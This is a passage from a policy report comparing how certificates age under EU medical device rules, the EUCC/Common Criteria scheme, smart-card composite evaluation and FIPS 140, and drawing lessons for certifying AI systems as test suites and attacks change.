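An expiry date evidently holds only if there is enough capacity to re-assess products before it arrives. Legislators extended the certificates rather than let them expire and leave hospitals short of devices. They may face the same choice again, because five-year certificates issued just before the 2027 and 2028 deadlines would all come up for renewal in 2032 and 2033. Certificates for AI systems could bunch in the same way if many providers apply shortly before the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect.

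### The December 2025 proposal

Under the Commission's new Article 56, the validity of certificates "shall not be limited in time". A notified body could still set an end date in exceptional cases if it justifies the limit. The Commission gives the example of a breakthrough device that reaches the market on limited clinical data and whose manufacturer has to collect more afterwards.

While a certificate is valid, the notified body would have to carry out periodic reviews that consider developments in the state of the art. The AI Act does not put this duty on notified bodies. The reviews would have to be proportionate to the device's risk class, but Article 56 itself sets no interval.

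The Commission would also relax several of the other checks.

| | Now | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Up to five years | No limit, with justified exceptions |
| At the end of that time | Re-assessment | No renewal; periodic reviews throughout |
| Surveillance audits | At least once a year | Every two years where there are no safety issues |
| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Only for a specific reason |
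| Technical documentation of medium-risk devices | Samples before certification and during surveillance | One representative device, and more only if data from use raise concerns |

Manufacturers and notified bodies could also agree on predetermined change control plans like those in the US. For changes outside a plan, the notified body would specify which ones the manufacturer can make freely, which it only has to report, and which need approval.

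The reviews depend on a device's risk class, and the Commission also wants to move some software into lower classes. This could leave AI with light reviews even when its tests go out of date quickly, because a risk class reflects how much harm a device could do. The tests for a high-risk hip implant may stay the same for many years, while researchers may replace within months the test set for medium-risk software that reads X-rays.

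The Commission argues against expiry on the grounds that renewals create paperwork, uncertainty and unnecessary costs. It expects the whole package to save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out an impact assessment, partly because it saw no viable alternatives to its measures, though several organisations have since suggested alternatives.

### What the industry and the notified bodies want

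MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, supports certificates with no end date. Its members pay for renewals, so they have a financial interest in the change. Manufacturers were also well represented in the Commission's autumn 2025 consultation, where companies and business associations sent about 61% of the 427 responses. Notified bodies sent five, and consumer organisations sent one.

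Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, accepts periodic reviews but wants a systematic way to decide how intensive they should be. *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance* (Taylor, 2026) describes Team-NB's plan, under which a notified body would monitor each device closely at first. It could reduce monitoring after three years if the manufacturer had complied consistently and the device had performed steadily in use, and reduce it again after six years if no problems had emerged. It would base these decisions on documented evidence, such as audit results, incident reports and how well the manufacturer had corrected earlier faults. It could increase monitoring immediately after a serious incident or a safety-related correction to devices in use.

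Visiting manufacturers with a good record less often is a sensible use of limited staff time, but the criteria that Taylor lists all concern the device and its manufacturer. A device could have a clean record for six years while the test behind its certificate became obsolete, and the notified body would watch it less as the test aged. Incidents are also a poor substitute for a new test if nobody notices the failures. When a program misses a small tumour, the doctor may never learn that it was visible on the scan.

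CEN-CENELEC objects that abolishing expiry would contradict ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifying management systems, which requires a recertification audit every three years. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because legislators are free to depart from a voluntary standard, and a mismatch does not by itself endanger patients. But it does cast some doubt on the savings, because many manufacturers also hold a certificate for their quality management system under ISO 13485, the medical device standard, and would still have to renew it every three years.

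TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, is more worried about safety. Its *Medizinprodukte*, a statement of 8 December 2026 on the member states' position, warns of gaps caused by fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. TÜV-Verband would rather offer lighter checks and lower costs to manufacturers that have proved their quality than reduce the requirements for everyone. Some of its members are notified bodies that earn money from these checks, but others share the concern. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several member states were wary of the cumulative effect of the simplifications.

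That worry seems justified, because the Commission wants to remove the expiry date and reduce the other checks at the same time. The new reviews would have to make up for both. An open-ended certificate with annual audits and regular sampling might still be safer than a five-year certificate with neither.

### Where the reform stands in December 2026

The European Parliament's public health committee has approved its version, which largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In June the Parliament was aiming for a full vote in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the vote will take place in December 2026.

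On 8 December, EU health ministers agreed a Council position that would keep recertification for high-risk devices, according to *MDR-Reform*, a statement from the German industry association Pharma Deutschland. Germany, France and Denmark had wanted to abolish it completely, which they estimated would save about €227 million a year. If that figure is comparable with the Commission's, recertification accounts for less than 8% of the expected savings, and the Council could keep it for some devices without giving up much of the reform's financial benefit. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

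The Commission also wants to take medical devices out of the AI Act's direct requirements by moving the two device regulations from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. It could then write AI requirements under the device regulations, taking account of those in the Act. Notified bodies would still have to meet the Act's rules on their competence to assess AI. Several member states support the move, though some want to strengthen the Commission's powers to set AI rules for the sector.

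AI medical devices are still due to come under the Act's direct requirements on 2 August 2028, unless legislators adopt the reform first. The reform would also end the uncertainty over how the Act's five-year cap applies to device certificates. But a medium-risk AI device could then have a certificate with no expiry date and, until the Commission wrote new rules, no specific AI requirements to meet.

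### Five years to adopt new label symbols

A recent change to a standard gives some idea of the pace the sector is used to. In 2026 the Commission cited a revised standard for the symbols on medical device labels, such as the "do not reuse" symbol, and gave manufacturers a five-year transition period, according to RAPS's *Commission gives medtech companies 5 years to adapt to symbols standard*.

For symbols, a five-year transition is reasonable. A manufacturer may have to redesign labels for hundreds of products, and a device with the old symbols works as well as before. Under the current rules, certificates also last at most five years, so every certificate valid at the start would come up for renewal before the transition ended. Without expiry, manufacturers and notified bodies could no longer rely on renewal as a time to check, and would have to track the deadline another way.

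A regulator could set a short deadline for running a new test on an AI device and publishing the result, and a longer deadline for passing the test. If the test shows that a program misses fractures in children's X-rays, doctors need to know within weeks, even if the manufacturer needs a year to retrain the model.

### Which would catch a changed test sooner?

Reviews can take place more often than renewals, but each one may be less thorough. Suppose a notified body checks a device every T years, and each check has a probability p of revealing that the test behind the certificate is out of date. If the test changes at a random moment, the next check is T/2 years away on average, and every miss adds another T years. The average delay is then

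T/2 + T(1 − p)/p = T(1/p − 1/2)

The table compares a five-year renewal that never misses with reviews every two years. The probabilities are invented, because no study has measured them.

| Type of check | Chance of noticing | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal every five years | 100% | 2.5 years |
| Review every two years | 80% | 1.5 years |
| Review every two years | 50% | 3 years |
| Review every two years | 20% | 9 years |

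Reviews every two years catch a changed test sooner, on average, than five-year renewals if each review has at least a 57% chance of catching it. This comparison favours renewals because it assumes they always catch the change, when they can miss it too, especially for devices outside the sample. But the formula also assumes that each review's chance of catching the change is independent of earlier reviews. A reviewer who never opens the technical documentation will miss the change every time, so the delay has no limit.

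When a certificate expires, the manufacturer must show that its device still complies or lose the certificate. During a review, as under the AI Act, the notified body can act against the certificate only if it finds that the requirements are "no longer met", and it must give the manufacturer time to correct the problem. Close cases therefore tend to go against the manufacturer at expiry but in its favour during a review.

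The notified body also has a commercial reason to avoid confronting the manufacturer, which is its customer. The Commission wants to counter this with closer oversight. At least every two years, a team including experts from the Commission and other member states would help assess each notified body, and the assessors would read a sample of its files. But the proposal would also cut fees by at least a quarter for small manufacturers and by at least half for the smallest. Several member states fear that this could put notified bodies' finances at risk. Such financial pressure would be unlikely to encourage thorough reviews.

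The proposal's new Article 55 could let authorities respond to a new test without waiting for a renewal or review. The Commission or the coordination group of national authorities could ask an expert laboratory to test any device in the laboratory's field if they had reasonable concerns. The notified body would have to give the laboratory's advice the utmost consideration and act on it where necessary. If similar devices had failed a new test, that might well count as a reasonable concern, although the article leaves that to the authorities.

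Periodic review looks better suited to AI than expiry alone, provided that a new test version triggers a review and someone runs the device on the new version. The Commission's text requires neither. A reviewer could consider the state of the art just by reading the manufacturer's account of it. Expiry is still a useful backstop because it takes effect even if everyone has overlooked the new test. The Council would keep expiry for high-risk devices, but most diagnostic AI is in the middle risk classes, where the notified body may never have read the device's technical documentation.

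## Common Criteria and the EU cybersecurity scheme: certificates against improving attacks

Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and passport chips, includes a procedure called re-assessment. When attackers learn new techniques, a laboratory can attack a certified product again, even if its maker has changed nothing, and what happens to the certificate depends on the result. Under the Commission's plan for medical devices, by contrast, a reviewer could consider the state of the art without anyone running a new test.

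The EU has its own version of Common Criteria, the EUCC, which has applied since 27 February 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out its rules. Makers cannot assess their own products under the EUCC, and a certificate lasts up to five years unless a national authority approves a longer period.

### What the laboratory evaluates

The maker first writes a security target, which lists the product's security functions and states which part of the product the laboratory will evaluate. For common types of product, a protection profile supplies a ready-made list of requirements. The laboratory sets up the product according to the maker's instructions, tests the listed functions and looks for vulnerabilities. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

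Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on experience as an evaluator at a US laboratory to explain that a certificate covers only one version of a product in one configuration, and only the functions inside the evaluation boundary. If the maker places company-directory logins outside the boundary, the laboratory assumes they are secure instead of testing them. A certificate can therefore leave out the features customers use most. Versions are defined just as strictly. One entry in TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) covers five releases of an NXP product, each with a number such as "JCOP 7.0 R1.64.0.2".

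Assurance levels show how thorough the evaluation was. The traditional scale runs from EAL1 to EAL7, but the US has dropped it and now evaluates every product in a category against the same protection profile. The EUCC has two levels, which depend on the vulnerability analysis. Levels 1 and 2 of that analysis count as "substantial", and levels 3 to 5 as "high".

### An attacker instead of a test suite

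The vulnerability analysis cannot follow prescribed steps as the functional tests do. The laboratory searches public sources for known weaknesses, works out how they might apply to the product, and tries to exploit them. The standard specifies how capable an attacker the product must resist. At the lower levels, the attacker has limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. For the "high" level, laboratories must be able to imitate attackers with significant skills and resources.

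A laboratory that evaluates a product in 2030 should therefore use the attacks known in 2030, even if nobody has published a new test suite. This gives the maker less legal certainty, because two laboratories may try different attacks. Patel points out that no prescribed step can find an unknown flaw, so the depth of the analysis depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. The maker also chooses and pays the laboratory. Researchers once broke into a certified PIN-entry device by making a hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside, an attack so cheap that nobody had thought to test for it.

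An AI certificate could also state how strong an attacker the tests assumed, much as EUCC labels have to show the level of vulnerability analysis. AILuminate's prompts imitate users with little or no skill at attacking chatbots, but a buyer would not know this from a grade of "Good".

### Maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment

The EUCC has separate procedures for changes to a product and for changes in the attacks against it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* clarified these procedures in December 2025.

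| What has changed | Procedure | Certificate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The product, with no harm to its assurance | Maintenance: the certification body checks the maker's analysis of the change | Same certificate, with a published maintenance report |
| The product, with possible harm to its assurance | Re-evaluation: the laboratory repeats the affected work | New certificate if the product passes |
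| Only the threats | Re-assessment: the laboratory attacks the unchanged product again | Confirmed, extended, withdrawn or replaced |

For the first two, the maker submits a report on the change, and the certification body decides whether it is minor or major. Several minor changes can together count as a major one. The Commission gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change.

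In a re-assessment, the laboratory that did the original evaluation reuses any results that still apply. It concentrates on the vulnerability analysis, but it must also collect new evidence on how the maker maintains its development environment. If the product passes, the certification body either confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body must withdraw the certificate, but it can issue another with a different scope.

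Suppose the invented face-identification system had such a certificate when the new kind of spoofing attack appeared in 2028. The laboratory would try the new attack on the system. If too many attempts succeeded, say 20%, the certification body would withdraw the certificate and might then issue one that covered only doors with a guard. The maker would know which outcomes were possible, and buyers could read the re-assessment report on the website of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

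### Nobody has to ask for a re-assessment

A certificate holder can request a review when the certificate has less than nine months left, or at any time to confirm that the product resists current attacks. The certification body can also start one for "other justified reasons". But a new attack technique does not automatically trigger a re-assessment, and a maker that expects to fail has little reason to request one early.

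National authorities must sample at least 4% of certificates each year, and they can ask the certification body to re-assess the products they select. If they picked 4% at random each year, a particular certificate would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.96⁵) of being selected at least once in five years. Authorities choose according to risk, so the chance should be higher for products that attackers care about. Even so, most certificates could expire without a second attack test.

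### Attack guides with version numbers

Laboratories need to agree on how to rate an attack, or a product could pass in one country and fail in another. The EUCC handles this through "state-of-the-art documents", which specify evaluation methods for particular technologies. The regulation lists them by version in an annex. In December 2025, for example, the Commission replaced version 1.2 of the guide to rating attacks on smart cards with version 2.

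A new version of the guide applies to evaluations, re-evaluations and re-assessments that begin after the amendment takes effect. Evaluations already under way can continue with the old version, and existing certificates remain valid. A maker therefore knows from the start which version applies. But a product whose evaluation began under version 1.2 in November 2025 could receive a certificate in early 2026 that lasts until 2031. The published certification report must name the versions used, so a buyer can find this out. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement for test suites.

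The Commission has to amend the regulation to change the list. In its *European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC)*, Eurosmart, the smart-card industry's association, has asked for a faster method. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), part of a set of technical rules shared by European certification authorities, instead tells smart-card evaluators to take account of the latest available attack documents. This keeps the tests more current, but the experts who write the documents can change what a product has to withstand without a new regulation.

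The EUCC sets a fixed date for moving to a new edition of the Common Criteria standard, as the US does for its cryptography standard, FIPS 140. Certification bodies can issue certificates under the older edition only until 31 December 2027. The rules may change further, because in 2026 the Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act, the law behind the scheme.

### When someone finds a vulnerability

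The holder of an EUCC certificate must monitor information about vulnerabilities, including those in components that the product depends on. When the holder learns of a possible vulnerability, it must record it and analyse its impact, taking into account the attacker strength on which the certificate is based. If only a stronger attacker could exploit the vulnerability, it is called "residual" and the product can keep its certificate. The holder must keep monitoring residual vulnerabilities because a change in how customers use the product could make them exploitable.

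A certificate holder must report a vulnerability without undue delay if it is likely to affect the product's conformity. If the vulnerability is not residual, the holder proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no remedy exists, the body must withdraw the certificate.

The certification body can suspend a certificate while the holder works on a remedy. A suspension lasts up to 42 days, and a national authority can extend it to a year in total. The holder must tell purchasers about it and give the reasons, except for details that would help attackers. ENISA's website shows whether each certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired, and which product versions it covers. The listing resembles the register for AI systems suggested in the section on antibiotic tests.

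According to Patel, when a maker releases a security patch, customers must either install it and leave the certified version or keep the certified version and its known flaw. The EUCC tries to avoid this by letting the maker include a patching procedure in the original certification. The laboratory checks the procedure in advance, and the maker can then use it.

| Patch | What the maker must do within five working days | Effect on the certificate |
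|---|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the evaluated part | Report it to the certification body | None |
| Makes a minor change agreed in advance | Send it to the laboratory for review | The certification body decides on an updated version |
| Fixes a confirmed critical vulnerability | Send it to the laboratory for re-evaluation | The certification body starts new certification work, but the maker can already release the patch |

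The second row resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans. The third goes further, because customers get an urgent repair before anyone outside the company has evaluated it. AILuminate has no such exception for repairs, and the EUCC's is narrow, since a major change that fixes a less serious vulnerability still needs an ordinary review. The patching rules also don't specify whether customers may treat a product as certified while the laboratory is still evaluating an emergency patch.

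### Smart cards and the 18-month limit

A bank card or passport contains a chip from one company and software that may come from several others. ENISA's *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024) explains that the industry wanted to evaluate a platform once and then use it in many products. The laboratory that evaluates the finished card therefore relies on the chip's earlier evaluation.

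Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018), the card's laboratory does not repeat the chip's functional tests. It does look for vulnerabilities in the finished card and try to exploit them, since the software may use the chip in a way its maker did not foresee. To help with this, the chip's laboratory gives the card's laboratory and certification body a confidential report on the attacks it tried and how well the chip's defences worked. The company that writes the card's software does not receive the report.

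The 2024 rules allow laboratories to reuse this report for at most 18 months. Within that time, the card's laboratory must submit its own evaluation report, including the full results of its attack tests. If several products build on one another, the oldest report in the chain determines the deadline. The card's certification body can require a re-assessment of the chip earlier if attack methods have changed significantly.

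Suppose a laboratory reports on a chip in January 2028. Another laboratory uses that report to evaluate an operating system for the chip, and issues its report in December 2028. A third evaluates a passport application that runs on both, and is ready to submit its results in September 2029. The report on the operating system is then nine months old, but the one on the chip is 20 months old. The third laboratory therefore can't rely on the chip report, and the chip has to be tested again.

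This gives the chip's maker a commercial reason to request a re-assessment. Without a recent report, its customers cannot certify new cards, so the maker may lose sales long before its own certificate expires. The rule does not depend on an authority noticing that the attacks have improved. It works less well for a chip that no longer goes into new designs, even if millions of people still carry cards containing it.

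The limit also applies only until the card's evaluation report is submitted, after which the card's certificate can run for its full term. sec-certs, a public database of security certificates, lists a French certificate for a chip that runs from December 2025 to December 2030, and one for identity-document software that runs from May 2026 to May 2031. If a card just meets the 18-month deadline and immediately receives a five-year certificate, the chip's attack report will be six and a half years old when that certificate expires. Passports often last ten years, so some will still be in use after that. Eurosmart (2022) raised the problem of documents already in use when it commented on a draft of the EUCC. Under that draft, a certification body would respond to a flaw by archiving the certificate and issuing another with a lower vulnerability-analysis level or a narrower scope, but people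 would still be carrying documents with the same chip.

The EUCC has a corresponding document on composite products, ENISA's *Composite product evaluation and certification for CC:2022* (2025).

Many AI products are built in layers too. A company that sells a hiring tool may use another firm's general-purpose model and rely on that firm's safety tests. A certifier could accept those tests only if they were recent, with an age limit much shorter than 18 months. The model's developer would then have to keep testing it against new jailbreaks for customers to be able to certify products built on it. The certifier would still have to test the finished tool, because the tool may use the model in ways the developer never tested.

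*ETR for composite evaluation* (2015), a report template from the SOG-IS group of European authorities, requires the laboratory evaluating a card to tell the chip's certification body about any weaknesses it finds in the chip, including those revealed by improved attacks. An AI certifier that found a new jailbreak in a hiring tool could have the same duty to tell whoever certified the underlying model.

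### ROCA and the Estonian identity card

In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how some Infineon chips generated cryptographic keys. An attacker could work out a secret key from the matching public key. Some of the affected chips had been certified as resistant to highly capable attackers.

More frequent re-assessment would probably not have found ROCA, because evaluators mostly repeat known kinds of attack. But faster communication would have helped once the researchers had reported it. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, trace what happened in Estonia, whose identity cards contained a vulnerable chip. An Austrian health-service provider sent a warning to EU member states on 20 June 2017. It named two affected products and the company that assembled them, but not the chip's maker. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until early September,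 shortly before local elections in which people could use them to vote online.

Janovsky and colleagues tested whether public certificates could have revealed the connection. They started with the two products in the warning, found the certificates of the chips inside them, and then found more than a hundred other certificates that referred to those chips. The certificate for Estonia's cards was not among them, because those cards used a different certified chip with the same cryptographic library.

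The EUCC now requires a certificate holder to warn holders of dependent certificates about a possible vulnerability, which should help when one certified product contains another. Estonia's case suggests that a public register should also list shared components. For AI, these might include a safety filter that several developers use in otherwise different models.

### How other certified products have fared

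Janovsky and colleagues also matched Common Criteria certificates with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates (about 5%) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (about 7%). These figures are probably underestimates, because the software could match only some of the products to entries in the database. They left smart cards out of the detailed analysis because that industry seldom reports vulnerabilities to the database.

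About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification, so the original evaluators could not have looked them up. The other 41% were already public, and a thorough search might have found many of them. However, matching a product's name and version does not show whether the flaw was inside the evaluated part.

Products that were evaluated more strictly tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but only slightly fewer of them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the level of vulnerability analysis had a correlation of −0.34 with average severity and −0.08 with the number of vulnerabilities. The stricter evaluation may not be the cause, because makers seek high and low levels for different kinds of products.

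The follow-up after certification looks weaker. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products with vulnerabilities that had become known since certification. One update contained an instruction to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Another fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three had been public beforehand. Several contained the argument that the flaw lay outside the evaluated part, but the detailed reasoning was in a report that is not public. *Chain of trust* (2024) likewise found cases in which makers responded to a vulnerability by narrowing the certificate's scope instead of repairing and recertifying the product.

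A narrower certificate may be accurate, but it is of little use to a customer who needs the excluded function. The EUCC still allows a new certificate with a different scope after a failed re-assessment, but it requires the certificate or its report to state the scope clearly. Since the December 2025 amendment, ENISA has also had to publish the security target. Both studies came out before the EUCC applied, so they cannot show whether its stricter duties have helped.

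### Do AI attackers make security assessments stale?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will bring security requirements to a much wider range of products, from cameras to robots. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. An EUCC certificate can provide a presumption of conformity with the Act, but CEN-CENELEC (2025) warns makers of secure chips that the certificate may cover less of a product than the Act does.

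Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that AI has already undermined the Act. The maker or a notified body assesses a product before it goes on the market, and again only if the maker substantially modifies it. Meanwhile, AI agents can find flaws that were once too expensive to look for, so an unchanged product may become easy to attack within weeks. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, AI systems found 86% of the flaws planted in a large body of software, at about $152 per task.

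Mayoral-Vilches also cites data on 3,549 vulnerabilities with known exploits. The median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 in 2021 and zero in 2025. Much of that fall happened before AI agents could do this work. The data exclude vulnerabilities that nobody exploited. If the years refer to when the vulnerabilities were disclosed, the recent medians are also biased downwards, because there has not yet been time for a flaw disclosed in 2025 to be exploited 771 days later.

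The paper's strongest point, which does not depend on these figures, is that a new attack tool does not trigger a new assessment under the Act, however many products it endangers, because it is not a modification of the product. The AI Act has the same gap for new test suites.

But the Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to update their risk assessments, test regularly and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period after the initial assessment. The European Union (2024) set this period at five years or more, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A maker that ignored a flaw discovered by an AI agent would therefore breach the Act even if its original assessment remained valid. Mayoral-Vilches accepts that these duties can cope with more flaws, but doubts that makers can fix them fast enough.

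The paper recommends "continuous" conformity, in which an AI agent keeps attacking and defending the product for as long as it is in use. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops such agents, and most of the evidence for this approach comes from the firm's own tools. Installing its Robot Immune System reduced the share of objectives an AI attacker achieved from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. These results suggest that the defence works in controlled tests on two robots, but they are weak grounds for requiring every manufacturer to run something similar, particularly since Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that the defending agent could itself be attacked.

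Two of the paper's more modest recommendations, re-assessment when threats change and a regularly updated description of what attackers can do, already have counterparts in the EUCC. The EUCC has a re-assessment procedure for unchanged products and a set of versioned attack guides, but it does not connect them. The Commission could require certification bodies to re-assess affected product types within a fixed time whenever it adopts a new guide. Laboratories would need enough staff to do this, since a full evaluation takes months or even years. A re-assessment should be quicker because it reuses earlier results, but if AI attackers improve from week to week, it may still be too slow without live monitoring between tests.

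## FIPS 140: replacing a test standard by a fixed date

When the Commission adopts a new attack guide under the EUCC, existing certificates stay valid. But when the US government replaced an edition of FIPS 140, its standard for cryptographic modules, it set a date years in advance on which all remaining certificates under the old edition would stop counting for new systems. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles the keys, such as the encryption library in a web server.

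The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the validation programme. An accredited laboratory tests each cryptographic module, and the programme's staff review the laboratory's report before they issue a certificate. US federal agencies that require encryption must use a validated module. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* explains that NIST regards data encrypted any other way as unprotected. Makers without a certificate therefore cannot sell to much of the federal market.

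A FIPS 140 certificate covers less than many buyers assume. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a critical but not hostile blog post, summarises the requirements. The cryptographic module must implement approved algorithms correctly, test itself when it starts, and be able to erase its keys. At the higher levels, it must also resist or respond to physical tampering. The certificate does not cover the application that uses the module or the people who control its keys.

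### Active, historical and revoked

Most certification schemes treat a certificate as either valid or not. FIPS 140 has an extra status in between.

| Status | New federal systems | Existing federal systems |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Allowed | Allowed |
| Historical | Not recommended | Allowed, if the agency accepts the risk |
| Revoked | Not allowed | Not allowed |

A module is normally active for five years. It then becomes historical, or does so earlier if NIST retires the standard or an algorithm behind the certificate. NIST's *Validated Modules* explains that historical status means the documents may no longer reflect current guidance, but the certificate isn't revoked. A module that relies on another module becomes historical when the other one expires, even if its own date is later, just as the oldest report in a chain of smart-card evaluations sets the deadline.

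NIST's advice is not entirely consistent on whether agencies may buy historical modules, for example as spare parts for a ten-year-old network. On historical certificates, NIST warns agencies not to include the module in new procurements, but *Validated Modules* allows them to buy it for older systems.

An AI regulator could use a similar status when a new suite version comes out. A building's owner could keep the face-identification system already at its doors, but a public authority could not choose the same system for a new building. If tests in the new version showed that a cheap mask opens the door, the regulator would need something closer to revocation, because this status would leave the people already relying on the system exposed.

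### From FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3

Most of these dates come from NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | The Secretary of Commerce approves FIPS 140-3 |
| September 2020 | The programme accepts the first submissions under it |
| September 2021 | New FIPS 140-2 submissions end, except for makers with an extension |
| April 2022 | The extensions end |
| December 2022 | The programme issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates |
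| September 2026 | All remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates become historical |

The first FIPS 140-3 certificates went to four versions of an Apple module, according to atsec's *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates* (2022). For about eight months before that, makers could no longer submit new modules under FIPS 140-2, and nobody had yet received a certificate under FIPS 140-3.

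The new edition contains few major technical changes. According to the Federal Register (2019) notice, it mostly replaces NIST's own text with references to international standards, because companies now build and sell commercial encryption worldwide. A module that became historical in September 2026 may therefore be about as secure as one that stayed active. New versions of AI test suites usually change more, so buyers would learn more from a "historical" label on an AI system.

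The number of modules that lost active status is uncertain. In April 2026 NIST counted over 1,000 active modules but did not separate the two standards. Certificate numbers allow a rough estimate. The first FIPS 140-3 certificate is number 4389, and by early December 2026 the numbers had reached at least 5601, a range of about 1,200. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counts 854 records under FIPS 140-3. If NIST numbers certificates consecutively, the other 360 or so were issued under the old standard, and none had reached its fifth year by September 2026. Most of these probably lost active status early because of the fixed date, along with some from late 2021 and 2022.

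### A date that held and a queue that didn't clear in time

By September 2020, NIST had published the September 2026 date, so makers had six years to prepare. NIST kept that date, whereas EU legislators repeatedly postponed their deadlines for medical devices, probably in part because missing NIST's deadline did less damage. Agencies could keep running existing systems on historical modules, but a hospital cannot buy more of a device whose certificate has expired.

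Knowing the date did not help a maker whose application was stuck in the queue. By February 2024, more than three years after submissions opened, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard, according to *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a consultancy. Corsec estimated the government's part of the wait at 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days the following May. A maker that finished its laboratory tests in mid-2024 and then waited two years would have received its certificate only a few months before the deadline.

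The programme responded with interim validation, which began in June 2024 for modules submitted before that year. NIST checked that the application was complete and relied on a signed checklist from the laboratory instead of doing its usual full review. The certificate carried a warning label and lasted two years, but a maker could extend it to the full five years by making a further submission before it expired. The first interim certificates were therefore due for extension from June 2026, while makers were also trying to replace their FIPS 140-2 certificates.

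atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* acknowledges that the lighter review gave less assurance. Opinions differ on how much time it saved. NIST credits interim validation with greatly speeding up its work, but Lawlor (2025), in slides from a testing laboratory, reports that the 2024 measures "didn’t significantly decrease timelines" and gives a queue of 13 to 15 months. In early 2026 NIST's programme manager, David Hawes, put the backlog at about six months, down from nearly two years in 2020. The last 30 validations had still taken 348 days on average, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The NIST laboratory responsible for the programme had lost about 89 employees in a year, and Hawes said the improvement had come in spite of those losses.

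On 24 July 2026, two months before the deadline, the programme was still working on 244 modules, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). By 30 November, the total in NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had fallen to 181. Of the 172 modules the list names, only 13 were waiting for a reviewer, while about 50 were waiting for their laboratory to answer comments, a delay that more reviewers would not have shortened.

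About 1,200 certificates in four years is 300 a year, more than the 200 a year needed to renew 1,000 modules every five years. If AI tests changed twice a year and 1,000 certified systems needed a full re-assessment for each new version, assessors would have to complete 2,000 a year, almost seven times the FIPS 140 rate. A regulator can choose a short transition period only if most of the re-testing needs no human reviewer.

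### Algorithms change on a faster schedule

FIPS 140 already separates the part that needs reviewers from the part that doesn't. The module standard refers to lists of approved algorithms, and a module's algorithms need their own validation, separate from the module's certificate. For example, the certificate for the Go programming language's encryption module runs until November 2031, and in its entry NIST cites algorithm validation A8028, which covers several of the module's encryption methods. NIST's *CMVP-Approved Security Functions and Methods* explains that NIST moved the lists of approved algorithms to web pages so that it can update them more quickly. The FDA made a similar change for antibiotic breakpoints.

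When NIST adds an algorithm test, it sets a date after which new module submissions must include it. For the seven tests that NIST lists as going live between January 2021 and January 2024, the deadline came three to six months after launch. Existing certificates didn't need the new test.

Retiring an algorithm is harder on existing certificates, and NIST decides case by case whether they keep their status.

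| Retired method | Last new submissions | Existing modules become historical |
|---|---|---|
| Older methods of agreeing on a shared key | December 2020 | July 2022 |
| Encryption with Triple-DES, a cipher from the 1970s | December 2023 | January 2024, for FIPS 140-3 modules only |
| Signatures with DSA, an older algorithm | February 2024 | No |

The change in key agreement requirements moved many modules to historical status on a single day, 1 July 2022, according to FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022). NIST had published the new requirements in April 2018, so makers had more than four years to meet them.

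A maker can sometimes keep its certificate without changing the product. When NIST retired some methods of encrypting keys at the end of 2017, it let makers of affected modules update only the certificate and its security policy, the document that describes how to use the module in its approved mode. According to its *Archived Notices*, NIST gave them until the end of June 2018 to do this for modules already on the historical list, and did not extend any expiry dates. Modules still in the queue had to comply fully before receiving a certificate. This seems a reasonable way to treat a narrow change. An AI maker might similarly keep its certificate by withdrawing a feature that fails a new test, provided customers can switch the feature off.

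### Fresh test items from a fixed specification

Algorithm testing is quick because a computer can both create and mark the tests. NIST's server generates new inputs for each test session, the laboratory or maker runs them through the module, and the server compares the outputs with the correct ones. Memorising the answers to an earlier session is therefore useless. The algorithm's specification is public and stays the same, so makers know exactly what to build without seeing the test items in advance. Public AI benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified failed to achieve this combination.

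Random inputs are good at finding common faults. If a fault affects a share q of all inputs, the chance that n random inputs reveal it is

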